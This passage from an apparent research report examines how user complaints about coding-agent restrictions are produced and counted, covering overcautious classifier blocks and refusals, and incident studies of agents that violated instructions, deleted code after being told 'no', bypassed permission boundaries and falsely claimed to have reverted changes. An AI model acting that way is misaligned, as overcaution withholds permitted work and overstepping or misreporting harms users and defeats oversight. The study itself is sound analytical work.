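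Some users supplied better evidence by changing one thing at a time. In the main thread, one person found that Opus 4.6 still worked as well as ever, and another found that Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, was generally fine. If the errors stop when only the model changes, the cause is probably something specific to the original model, such as its classifier.

Agreement between the two venues also helps rule out some explanations. A bug in Claude Code, or an instruction that it adds to files, should not affect Cursor users, nor should a bug in Cursor affect Claude Code users. Complaints from both groups therefore point to what the products share, which is Anthropic's model and its safeguards. clawdbytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a similar complaint from a third venue, Hacker News, where a Claude Code user reported seemingly random blocks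 since the Opus 4.7 update, including one when the user tried to view the help text of a script for Firefox settings.

But complaints in the three venues are not independent evidence of how often the classifier is wrong. One badly chosen threshold at Anthropic would produce complaints in all of them on the same day, and people who read about the blocks elsewhere may recognize their own problem and report it too. The explanations for the blocks are even less independent. Cursor's staff stressed that they only pass on Anthropic's decision, so their account of the stricter safeguards is second-hand, and users who repeat it add no further evidence.

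Merged threads make reports harder to count. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) began as a separate report that the filter had blocked a change of one setting from true to false. Moderators merged it into the main thread, and its text now appears in both places. The text of *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* also appears in both. A researcher who downloads every page will count these two reports twice, though the request IDs in some users' posts can help identify copies.

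### Codex accounts and reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a device or program works by studying the finished product. In autumn 2026 a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy with Claude Code and Codex, and people used it to revive abandoned gadgets and remove advertising from their televisions. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude Code then began to refuse such work, and that OpenAI warned some Codex users or restricted their accounts.

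The first reports of Codex bans date from October 12, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. The best-documented case involves a security researcher known as log4j. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse" on October 23, two days after log4j published work on their own Samsung television. log4j also lost about $500 of credit. On November 3 OpenAI restored the account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

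In between, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni had written on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. His statement agrees with the formal apology, which is good evidence that OpenAI had not meant to ban the practice. It is weaker evidence about other accounts, because "mostly" leaves room for deliberate bans, OpenAI's email to log4j did not mention reverse engineering, and Cornelißen found no official statement or change of policy. The case was also famous by then. A banned user with no audience may have waited longer for a correction or never received one, and the press would have been unlikely to report it.

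Koebler found these complaints on Reddit, Discord and X. A study limited to GitHub could have missed the bans entirely, although Cornelißen found related reports in the Claude Code tracker. One user there had been analyzing a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another had been analyzing an old game.

### Claude Code and existing games

In the same weeks, Claude Code began to refuse some work on games. Users found that Anthropic's servers had started sending it a new instruction around October 27. According to *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), the instruction was to build original games but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. Users had no setting to turn the instruction off.

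This time the company confirmed the limit. Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the team had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates the usage policy. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* quotes the statement, and PartiePrise's *Anthropic interdit à Claude Code de recréer des jeux existants* (2026) dates it to October 30. Two days later, Constantin still wrote in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (2026) that Anthropic had announced no change, and noted that the changelog did not mention one. A researcher who had checked only the changelog and the tracker would have classified the refusals as unexplained.

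Constantin read the original complaint, number 106,167 in the tracker. In it, the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, objected that a blanket rule cannot distinguish piracy from commissioned work. A commenter replied that such a version is an unauthorized port like any other unless the rights holders have ordered it.

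An update to the complaint suggests that user reports may not reliably show when a restriction took effect. Claude Code kept doing the work after the rule reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when the developer asked it whether the rule affected their projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suspected that the project's memory or version history now contained the refusal. If that is right, news about a written restriction can itself cause refusals by prompting worried users to ask their agents about it, and the number of complaints would depend on press coverage as well as the rule.

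Anthropic revised the instruction within a week. By November 5, Claude would offer an original game in the same genre when a user asked for a copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Osmani conceded that Claude Code had been resisting "game projects it should have just built", so some of the October complaints were justified by Anthropic's own standard. Osmani did not name the projects, and the wargame adaptations may still fall under the ban.

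| | Codex and reverse engineering | Claude Code and existing games |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to users | Warnings, restricted and closed accounts | The agent declined the work |
| What stopped them | OpenAI's safeguards against cyber abuse | Two sentences in the prompt |
| Developer's explanation | Mostly accidental | Intended, later conceded to be too broad |
| Diagnosis | Faulty | Too broad |
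| Remedy | Correct the safeguard, restore accounts | Rewrite the instruction |

In both cases users wrote that an AI company had suddenly stopped them from doing legitimate work, and many assumed that it had changed its policy. The policy on games had changed, but as far as outsiders can tell, no policy change was behind the Codex bans. Refusals of reverse engineering in Claude Code have a different explanation. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, it listed searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs among the tasks that its classifiers catch, and much reverse engineering looks like that. Koebler treats the blocks at both companies as a sign that large AI firms protect other large firms from their customers. Anthropic's game rule, which it justified on intellectual property grounds, fits that reading better than the Codex bans that OpenAI reversed with an apology.

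### Exemptions for verified users

Many blocked users want the provider to exempt them rather than remove the safeguard. The wargame developer asked Anthropic to let professionals verify their work. Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy has no exceptions, though staff later took over the tickets. The Hacker News user who disliked the malware checks pays $200 a month and argued, "They already know who I am." A subscription identifies a customer but does not show what they intend to do.

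Anthropic offers such an exemption for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access with fewer blocks, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can obtain only Defense. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept security requirements, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It may turn down organizations whose main business is not defensive, whose identity it cannot confirm, or whose government could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw approval, which covers only an organization's own systems, so a firm must apply again to use its access for clients.

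The ordinary application process does not cover some blocks. Anthropic's earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, lists ransomware development and mass data theft as prohibited uses with almost no defensive purpose.

The angriest account of the program comes from a product engineer in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but a safeguard interrupted the repair. The engineer objects that applicants wait for days, hand over an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be refused. This mostly matches Anthropic's own description, except that organizations that already have such an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it in the program. Everyone else has to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

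The same post contains both a probable false positive and a probable intended limit. Anthropic's current help page lists patching known issues among the everyday tasks that need no verification, so the classifier should have let the repair through. But the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted for use against the service. That is close to exploit validation, which the page gives as an example of work that may need approval. A coder should split such a post into two reports.

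Verification does little for people whose work has nothing to do with security. Cursor's staff directed users to the verification program if they were sure of a false positive on a legitimate security or research project, but the author of a web calculator has no security credentials to present. These users need a more accurate classifier. Approved users can still be blocked. According to one complaint summarized by SC Media, Claude failed to recognize a customer's approved exemption when the customer used the API, which lets other programs access Claude. Anthropic advises approved customers who are still blocked to check that an administrator has assigned them the access and that they are in the right workspace.

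The argument for the safeguards is that a classifier receives a task and its context, but no proof of who owns the device or how the result will be used. The same analysis of a television's software could help its owner remove advertising or help someone else break into thousands of televisions, and Cornelißen points out that the classifier cannot tell the two apart. Verification supplies some of the missing information, which is why Anthropic asks about the applicant's work, customers and government.

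The engineer behind ./techtipsy replies that criminals use models without safeguards instead of applying for approval. The engineer finished the repair with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For tasks that such a model can handle, the safeguard slows defenders and stops few attackers. The objection is weaker for tasks that only the most capable restricted models can do. User reports cannot show how many tasks belong to each group, because attackers stopped by a classifier have no reason to say so in public, and any who did complain would probably describe their requests as legitimate work.

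## Reports of restrictions that failed to hold

Some Claude Code users objected to blocks on harmless requests, but others complained in the same tracker that nothing had stopped the agent from breaking their instructions. One developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. Claude then claimed to have undone the change, but it had not. In a report listed by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code kept committing and pushing code without permission despite written rules, and did so again after the user corrected it in the same session.

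### 547 confirmed safety failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected reports of this kind to learn how coding agents cause harm during ordinary work, without an attacker. They considered 19 systems and kept the issue trackers of 13, including Claude Code, with 16,586 issues in total. Three open-weight language models voted on which issues described safety failures and selected 789. The lead author and two other annotators read these and confirmed 547, or 3.3% of the original issues.

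They then labeled each incident with one or more of 33 risk types. The table shows the types that matter most for restrictions.

| Risk type | Incidents | Share of 547 | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | The agent disregarded an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | It permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorization |
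| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | It got around an access control, deny list or permission boundary |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | It lost track of the project's state or of earlier limits |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | It claimed, without evidence, to have done something |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 8.0% | It exposed passwords, keys or other sensitive data |
| False refusal | 12 | 2.2% | It treated a safe, authorized command as a policy violation |

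Of these types, only authorization bypass clearly involves an enforced restriction. The much larger group consists of violations of instructions, some of which told the agent to do something rather than to leave something alone. Other incidents may have involved no restriction at all. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset and received a bill for $2,400 six months later. Al Hasan and Biswas mention no spending limit that the agent ignored. This user needed a new limit, unlike the developer with the broken web service, who needed code to enforce an existing one.

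The researchers rated about 60% of the incidents they kept as high severity (176) or critical (150). High severity means serious damage that takes extensive manual work to repair, and critical means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the deletion of thousands of lines of working code. The 60% is weak evidence of how often an ignored instruction causes serious harm, because the researchers had already dropped functional bugs without operational impact, and people are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss.

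It is also unclear how many of these failures a better harness (the software around the model) would have prevented. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, a result they call preliminary.

### Twelve false refusals and fifteen over-triggered guardrails

Al Hasan and Biswas give two figures for excessive caution. They count 12 false refusals among the risk types and 15 incidents (2.7%) in which an over-triggered safety guardrail contributed to the failure. They do not comment on the difference. The first figure comes from coding what the agent did and the second from coding why it did it, and a guardrail that reacts to harmless material can cause failures other than refusals.

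One report serves as the example for both false alarms and permission prompts that failed to hold. A developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. Claude Code treated the list as a violation and proposed to change the file. The user answered "no", and the agent deleted the code anyway. A codebook that allows only one label per report would record only one of these two problems.

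The paper doesn't make clear how many of the 12 false refusals are also among the 15. The study therefore contains between 15 and 27 incidents of excessive caution, which is at most 5% of the total.

Even these small counts are uncertain. After training, the two other annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author (kappas of 0.93 and 1.00), but the validation sets contained only 30 and 39 issues. At a rate of 2.2%, those 69 issues would include one or two false refusals, too few to test whether annotators recognize them consistently. The data also seem to end in January 2026, three months before Opus 4.7 prompted the many complaints about usage-policy blocks.

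### Asking too rarely and asking too often

Reddit provides a comparison from outside the trackers. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, where the way an agent carries out a task departs from the user's expectations, even if the result is fine. Using GPT-5.1 as a classifier, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

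The researchers found 276 cases of under-escalation, in which the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and 81 of over-escalation, in which it asked for confirmation when it should clearly have gone ahead. They also found 498 cases in which the agent did work outside the task, and 88 in which it bypassed or disabled a security control.

The paper's counts come from real posts, but the researchers paraphrased the individual posts they cite, including one from a user who complained that a human colleague would stop and ask, while Copilot does not. GPT-5.1 wrote the longer first-person stories in the appendix for a survey, basing each set on 10 to 15 real reports, with instructions to keep the messiness of real posts. One of these stories, about an agent on GitHub that kept presenting plans instead of splitting up a file, reads like a real complaint about too many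 confirmations but can't be counted as one.

The 81 cases also leave out many of the complaints users have about too many prompts. The classifier's instructions excluded product bugs and interface complaints unless they concerned the agent's own decisions. When Codex asks for approval because its sandbox has blocked a command, the harness triggers the request, so the classifier may have excluded complaints about it.

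How many cases the classifier missed is also unclear. Mittal and colleagues checked it on 95 posts and estimated that it found about two-thirds of the failures. They chose 70 of those posts from ones the classifier had flagged and 25 at random. The classifier found failures in 2.7% of all posts, and at that rate 25 random posts would contain fewer than one failure on average. If the classifier overlooks mild complaints about unnecessary questions more often than dramatic ones about deleted databases, the true ratio is lower than 3.4.

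### How the inclusion rule sets the ratio

Al Hasan and Biswas found 18 violated instructions for every false refusal, but their selection rules removed most reports of blocked work before anyone counted them, so the ratio does not show how much more often agents are too loose than too strict. The researchers excluded six agent frameworks because the frameworks' trackers mostly contained problems with tools and local environments. They also removed setup errors from the remaining trackers, as well as functional bugs with no operational impact. A sandbox that stops a test suite is a problem with a tool, looks like a setup error and destroys nothing, so a report about it could have been excluded on all three grounds.

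The bug study by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many such reports are missing. Out of 26,675 issues of every kind, they attributed 149 bugs to insufficient permissions, security restrictions or content filtering. At that rate, the 16,586 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas started with would include about 93. Excluding the 85 bugs that may involve ordinary file permissions lowers the estimate to about 40. Both estimates exceed the 15 to 27 incidents of excessive caution in the final collection, although the two studies used different sets of trackers.

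| Study | Reports admitted | Too strict | Too loose | Loose per strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Safety failures with operational impact | 12 false refusals | 221 violated instructions | 18 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Agent conduct that broke a user's expectations | 81 unnecessary questions | 276 missing questions | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Closed issues labeled as bugs | 149 blocked operations | 145 ignored instructions | 1.0 |
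| The Register | Complaints about usage-policy blocks | More than 30 | None, by design | 0 |

The Register counted complaints in the Claude Code tracker in April 2026. It found more reports of excessive caution in that month than Al Hasan and Biswas have in their whole collection, because it searched specifically for them.

The effect can be written as a formula:

observed ratio = true ratio × (share of loose reports admitted / share of strict reports admitted)

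Suppose a tracker contains 1,000 complaints that restrictions were too loose and 1,000 that they were too strict. A study of safety failures might include 60% of the loose reports and 3% of the strict ones, giving 600 against 30, or 20 to 1. A study of blocked work with the opposite rates would find 1 to 20 in the same tracker, without either team misreading any reports.

The ratio also depends on which categories researchers compare. Mittal and colleagues' ratio of 3.4 to 1 compares missing questions with unnecessary ones. Adding the other ways an agent can exceed its authority, such as working outside the task and bypassing controls, raises the first count to 956 and the ratio to almost 12 to 1.

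To compare the two complaints, a study should therefore select reports by subject rather than by harm. It would admit every report about a restriction, record whether the user found the restriction too strict or too loose, and only then rate the harm. To reuse an existing collection, a researcher could read a random sample of the original issues, apply the collection's inclusion rule, and estimate the two admission rates in the formula. Both complaints are rare, so the sample would have to be large or enriched with issues found by keyword search.

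### What users do when a restriction fails

Most of these reports describe a failure without proposing a new restriction. Al Hasan and Biswas also removed "feature requests framed as safety concerns", so explicit demands for firmer limits are harder to find in their data. They could have excluded a request for a lock on production databases from a user who had not yet lost one, but they would have kept a report of a lost database. Zhong and colleagues kept a few requests for firmer limits.

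Some users tighten the limits themselves. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study of developers who use coding assistants, one participant took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another wrote a configuration file before starting a task, to set style rules and constrain the agent. Participants had developed these habits without guidance from their employers. People who solve the problem this way have little reason to post about it, so trackers probably understate the demand for firm limits.

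Other users respond to failures by adding instructions. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users how they had dealt with particular failures, or would deal with them. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term response, at 36%. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one favored new instructions and more manual checking. An instruction takes seconds to write, but ignored instructions are the most common failure in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, perhaps partly because people write so many of them.

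Models may be getting better at following instructions. In the Reddit data, the share of failures that involved ignored instructions, abandoned plans and similar lapses fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. Part of that fall may only reflect growth in another category, complaints about agents that run on without making progress. Al Hasan and Biswas report a similar decline in contextual forgetting, from 22 labels in September 2025 to seven in December and five in January. But they accessed the issues they cite on January 7, so the January figure may cover only about a week. If so, it suggests a rise rather than a further fall.

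### Whether the two demands conflict

Users' demands for fewer prompts and firmer limits are compatible if they apply to different actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of the 107 respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, so at least 67% must have given both answers. Most were also more willing to grant access with a clear boundary (81.3%) or in an isolated environment (82.2%).

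Many also had absolute limits. They would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), administrator rights (56.1%) or permission to delete files (23.4%). Some interviewees did not want an agent to perform any Git operation by itself, whereas GitHub's coding agent can commit and push code to its own branch.

The 73 users in Mittal and colleagues' survey made a similar distinction. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, they rated unnecessary questions 1.93, among the lowest of the 23 categories, and bypassed security controls 4.24, the highest. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and only five of the 17 who rated bypassed controls had experienced one. People who had not experienced a failure tended to rate it as more severe, but by less than one point, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the 2.3-point gap between the two ratings.

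These answers support a design that lets routine, reversible actions proceed and firmly limits irreversible ones. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend a similar design, with permissions that vary by task, checkpoints for undoing changes, and human approval for sensitive operations. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested tended to use constant prompts or automatic review instead.

People may not choose firm limits even when a product offers them. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Thirty-five participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information,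 deleting something and reading private information.

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for 16. Ten of those 16 covered private information, so at most six participants can have ruled out deletion. When prompted, the group as a whole approved 133 of the 199 requests that exceeded the task. One request was to permanently delete an old timesheet, which no task required, and 17 of the 29 people who saw it agreed. The share of excessive actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who set no rules and had to approve every action individually.

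Participants in the experiment could not lose real files, which may have made them more relaxed. The categories were also broad, and because the assigned tasks included a legitimate deletion, a "never" rule would have blocked necessary work. Still, the results give reason to doubt that users who want firm limits on deletion will set them, and that an approval prompt can serve as a firm limit.

Demands to loosen and to tighten restrictions conflict for some actions. A ban on deletion would have protected the Gemini CLI user in Yan's incident study who lost thousands of notes, but the Codex users who could not clear their cache folders complained about such a block. The harness often can't determine from a delete command whether a backup exists or whether the user has checked the files. For each request to loosen or tighten a restriction, a coder should therefore record the action involved,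 whether the user could have undone it, and whether the user had authorized it.

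## Correcting for who reports and what gets counted

Careful coding of posts can establish what each user wanted, but only for the users who posted. Most people who run into a restriction never write about it, and those who do are not a random sample. The number of posts counted also depends on how developers and their bots close, merge and label them.

### A model of reporting

Three quantities determine how many reports a restriction produces:

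reports = users exposed × chance of being blocked × chance that a blocked user reports it

"Blocked" here includes users whom a restriction only slows down. Counting posts gives the product of the three numbers but none of them separately. Suppose 200,000 people use a coding agent that has both approval prompts and a safety classifier.

| | Approval prompts | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Users exposed | 200,000 | 200,000 |
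| Chance of being blocked in a month | 50% | 1% |
| Users blocked | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a blocked user reports it | 0.05% | 5% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

The prompts hinder 50 times as many people as the classifier, but the classifier draws twice as many complaints because a user it blocks is 100 times as likely to report the problem. A gap like this is plausible because a block from the classifier can end the task, while a prompt takes a few seconds to answer, and anyone who tires of prompts can switch them off without telling anybody.

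The number of people each restriction affects is not enough to show which one does more harm. If each of the 100,000 users loses ten minutes a month to prompts, and each of the 2,000 loses an eight-hour working day a month to the classifier, the monthly totals are nearly equal, at about 16,700 and 16,000 hours.

Researchers can use the number of reports to estimate how many users were hindered only if they know what share of hindered users file reports, and they rarely know that share. Fifty reports could come from 5,000 hindered users if 1% of them report, or from 500,000 if 0.01% do.

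Surveys give a rough idea of how few users post feedback. In *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues (2021) asked 1,040 software users about feedback they had written online. Only 31% had ever written any in an app store, on a product forum or on social media, and 13% had done so on a product forum. These figures cover any product at any time, so the chance that someone reports one particular prompt or block is usually much lower. Most respondents were students, and the survey took place in December 2019, before coding agents existed, so the percentages can't go directly into the formula.

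### Users who stop complaining

In a second survey, Tizard and colleagues asked 936 people why they had not written about software that disappointed them. The three most common reasons were that they looked for an existing answer, looked for another app, or expected a solution to take too long. All three also apply to complaints about restrictions. A user who finds a thread explaining how to turn off prompts doesn't need to start another, so one helpful answer can reduce the number of complaints even if users dislike the prompts as much as before.

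Suppose 6,000 users dislike a product's approval prompts. Each month, 1% of those still willing to complain do so, and 20% of those still willing fall silent. Half of those who fall silent switch the prompts off, 30% change to another product, and the rest keep answering prompts but no longer expect a complaint to help.

| Month | Still willing to complain | Complaints | Fallen silent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
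| 1 | 6,000 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 48 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3,840 | 38 | 2,160 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 31 | 2,928 |
| 5 | 2,458 | 25 | 3,542 |
| 6 | 1,966 | 20 | 4,034 |

By the sixth month, complaints have fallen by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, although the developer has changed nothing and all 6,000 people dislike the prompts as much as before. About 4,000 of them have stopped complaining. Of these, about 2,000 work without prompts, 1,200 have left and 800 still click through the prompts. The number of complaints can also hold steady while people stop complaining. If 1,200 new users who dislike the prompts arrive every month, complaints stay at 60, but 6,000 people have stopped complaining by the sixth month.

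Developers may read this silence as a lack of interest. In *Auto-close timeframe for bugs is only 20 days! Far too short!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, staff wrote that a problem is unlikely to get priority if it is reported once and then not again for several versions. That makes sense for a rare crash, but users may stop reporting a restriction they can switch off, even if everyone who encountered it disliked it.

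Most users who don't post about a restriction may have nothing to complain about, so their silence isn't evidence that they dislike it. Complaints can fall because the developer fixed the problem, or because critics turned the restriction off or left. Continued questions about how to disable the restriction suggest the second explanation, as do final posts from earlier complainants that mention a changed setting or a different product. A researcher can follow the accounts that complained in a given month and record whether each later reported a fix, turned the restriction off, left, or stopped posting.

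Complainants who disappear will often be the largest group. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, analyzed 496,766 reports from the tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that 64% of the email addresses had taken part in only one report. A study should publish the share of complainants who disappeared instead of counting them as satisfied. *Role of General Users in the Lifecycle of Scientific Software* (2026) describes general users as a "silent majority" and recommends looking for them outside the tracker, through usage statistics, crash reports, surveys and direct contact.

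Complaints can also fall because fewer people run into the restriction. If complaints about Claude Code's permission prompts dropped after auto mode became the default, that would not show that people mind the remaining prompts any less.

### Eight other biases

The table lists other reasons why the number of reports can mislead, with a sign and a remedy for each.

| Source of bias | Direction | Sign | Remedy |
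|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, English-speaking reporters | Too many reports about advanced setups, too few from beginners and speakers of other languages | Custom configurations; hardly any posts in other languages | Search other languages and beginners' forums; count groups separately |
| Severe or surprising events | Too many disasters, too few routine delays | Almost no mild reports | Publish a separate count for each level of severity |
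| Press attention and new releases | Temporary rise | Posts that link to articles or describe old events | Date each report by the event, not the post |
| Duplicates and votes | Either way | The same accounts in several threads; votes spread over similar issues | Group reports and count distinct accounts |
| Automatic closing | Too many problems appear solved | Bots close issues at fixed intervals | Include closed issues; record who closed them and why |
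| Changing labels | Either way | A label's share jumps on one date | Recode samples from before and after the jump |
| Reports written by AI | More reports, which look better supported | A disclosure; many similar posts from one account | Count accounts; grade evidence rather than detail |
| Campaigns by interested users | Too many reports on one side | New accounts, shared wording, a common link | Publish totals with and without the suspect posts |

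### Who writes, about what, and when

Among the people Tizard and colleagues surveyed, 20% of those who had worked in software had written on a product forum, compared with 12% of the others. At these rates, if a product had equal numbers of both groups and both met the same problem equally often, people who had worked in software would be 62% of those posting. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have written on forums (18% against 8%). Linux users and people who spend many hours a day on a computer also wrote more.

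Complaints about coding agents probably overrepresent people who write their own rules, run unusual sandboxes and know how to attach a log. A beginner who meets the same error may not realize that a restriction caused it. Studies that keep only fixed or confirmed reports increase this bias. In the Mozilla data, about 8,000 people, or 6% of ordinary reporters, filed half of the reports that developers fixed.

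Language differences can keep a whole category of fault out of an English-language tracker. Users of English-language Windows would not encounter the Codex sandbox fault caused by translated group names, and those who do encounter it may be less likely to post in such a tracker. The surveys did not measure how well people write English, so they provide no figure to correct for this.

Severe events are also more likely to be reported. Suppose permission prompts interrupt 10,000 people for ten minutes each, and agents destroy the projects of 100 others. If 0.1% of the first group and 10% of the second write about it, each group produces ten reports. Half of the reports then describe destroyed projects, although these make up only about 1% of the events. Surprise probably makes a report more likely too. A user who expects a prompt before every command has less reason to post than one who chose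 full access and still gets prompts.

Timing matters because attention affects how likely people are to report a problem. Ko and Chilana found that the number of ordinary reporters rose sharply before Firefox releases, when many people were testing unfinished versions. News coverage can have a similar effect by telling users that others share their problem. This is one reason to be cautious about the surge in complaints about Claude Code in April 2026.

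Dating reports by when the block happened, rather than when the user posted, helps separate new blocks from older ones. Suppose 40 people complain about a block in the week after an article appears. If 25 of them describe blocks from earlier months, only 15 belong to that week, and the other 25 show that the problem is older than the article. Many posts don't say when the block happened, but the product version often narrows it down.

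### Votes as a measure of demand

Adding a thumbs-up to a GitHub issue takes one click, so some votes come from people who would never write a report. But votes come only from people who found the page, and an issue that has been open for a year has had more time to attract visitors than one from last week. An issue with 80 votes after 40 weeks has gained two a week, while one with 20 votes after two weeks has gained ten a week. The weekly rate still depends on whether someone linked to the issue from Reddit.

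When users report the same problem in several issues, their votes are split among them. azkore examined twelve Claude Code issues about renamed sessions that users could no longer find or resume. By March 14, 2026, seven of the twelve were closed, four of them as duplicates, but users still had the problem. A related issue about lost session history had 45 thumbs-up. These bugs are unrelated to restrictions, but the bots that process these issues also process complaints about sandboxes and prompts.

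Votes also affect which complaints remain visible. Anthropic's script for closing inactive issues skips any with at least ten thumbs-up. Suppose twelve reports of one sandbox fault get four thumbs-up each, 48 in all, and a single report of another fault gets ten. The script can close all twelve and leave the single report open. Anyone who then looks only at open issues will miss the more popular complaint.

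Votes on duplicate issues can't be added together, because one person can vote on several of them. Counting each account once across the votes, reports and comments in a group of duplicates gives a minimum number of interested accounts, but not an estimate of how many users want the change.

Votes also don't show how many people oppose a request. Users who rely on a confirmation prompt before deletions have little reason to browse requests to remove it, so 200 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down don't mean that 98% of users want it gone. Two people who vote for fewer prompts may want different changes, such as a bug fix or the removal of all limits. Votes are most useful for comparing similar requests opened in the same tracker at about the same time.

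Duplicate reports can also keep arriving after the developer has dealt with a problem. Among ordinary reporters' submissions to Mozilla, 42% were duplicates, and 73% of these concerned problems that developers fixed. Two-thirds of that 73%, or nearly half of all the duplicates, arrived after somebody had attached a proposed patch. A count of complaints about a sandbox fault may therefore stay high for some time after the repair, and a reader can tell only from the version numbers that the reporters are running old software.

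### Issues that close without a solution

Anthropic's script marks an issue as stale after 14 days without activity and closes it after another 14 if nobody comments. It doesn't mark issues that Anthropic has assigned to someone. The script records every closure as "not planned", a reason maintainers can also choose when they turn down a request. Anyone who counts all "not planned" closures as refusals will therefore include complaints that employees may never have read.

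A user on Cursor's forum objected that bug threads closed after about 20 days, "creating an illusion of resolution". Another described a thread that was marked as solved and closed after 22 days, although the problem remained. In *Auto-close timeframe for bugs is only 20 days! Far too short!*, staff extended the limit to 30 days for new threads and said that bugs they had linked to their internal tracker would stay open. They added that a new report with full details is often more useful than a "me too" on an old thread. If users follow that advice, there will be more threads and fewer replies, even if no more people have the problem.

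A large cleanup can shrink a backlog quickly. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes one at Next.js, a framework for building websites. The maintainers had been closing issues after two years of inactivity, and later after 18 months, but found inactivity "a poor stand-in for relevance" because an old report could still describe a real bug. In August 2026 they had an AI agent investigate every open issue, then reviewed its findings themselves. Open issues fell from 2,244 to 995 in less than four weeks.

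Of the 1,462 issues closed in that period, 37% concerned problems that developers had already fixed, 19% were duplicates, and 16% described expected behavior. For a tracker of agent complaints, the last category matters most because it would include reports of sandboxes that block test suites by design.

Next.js let people ask for an issue to be reopened within 14 days, and by September 4 only three of the 1,462 closed issues were open again. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. But this test has the weakness of all complaint data, because it depends on people who still follow an old report. Those who had found a workaround or left Next.js would have no reason to object. The 14 days also had not yet passed for the most recent closures. Having someone else review a random sample of the closed issues would be a better check.

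### Labels that do not mean what they say

Filtering by label loses many complaints about restrictions, and the reports that remain can be mislabeled. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) measured how often reports were mislabeled in the trackers of five open-source Java projects. Herzig read all 7,401 closed and fixed reports and categorized each by written rules. Just then classified the 3,093 that seemed mislabeled, without seeing the categories Herzig had assigned. The two disagreed on 340 of these and settled them together.

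In total, 42.6% of the reports had the wrong type. Of those labeled as bugs, 33.8% described something else, such as an improvement, a new feature or a correction to the documentation. This affected later research, because researchers often use bug reports to find the most error-prone parts of a program. Of the files this method would mark as defective, 39% had never had a bug. The true error rates may be higher, since nobody rechecked the labels Herzig had accepted.

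The report forms caused part of the problem. Three projects used Jira, a tracker with many report types, and two used Bugzilla, which offered fewer. In the Jira projects, at most 9% of feature requests had the wrong label, but in the Bugzilla projects 57% and 60% did, apparently because users had no better option for anything that was not a bug. Comparing Claude Code's tracker with Cursor's forum could produce a false difference in the same way.

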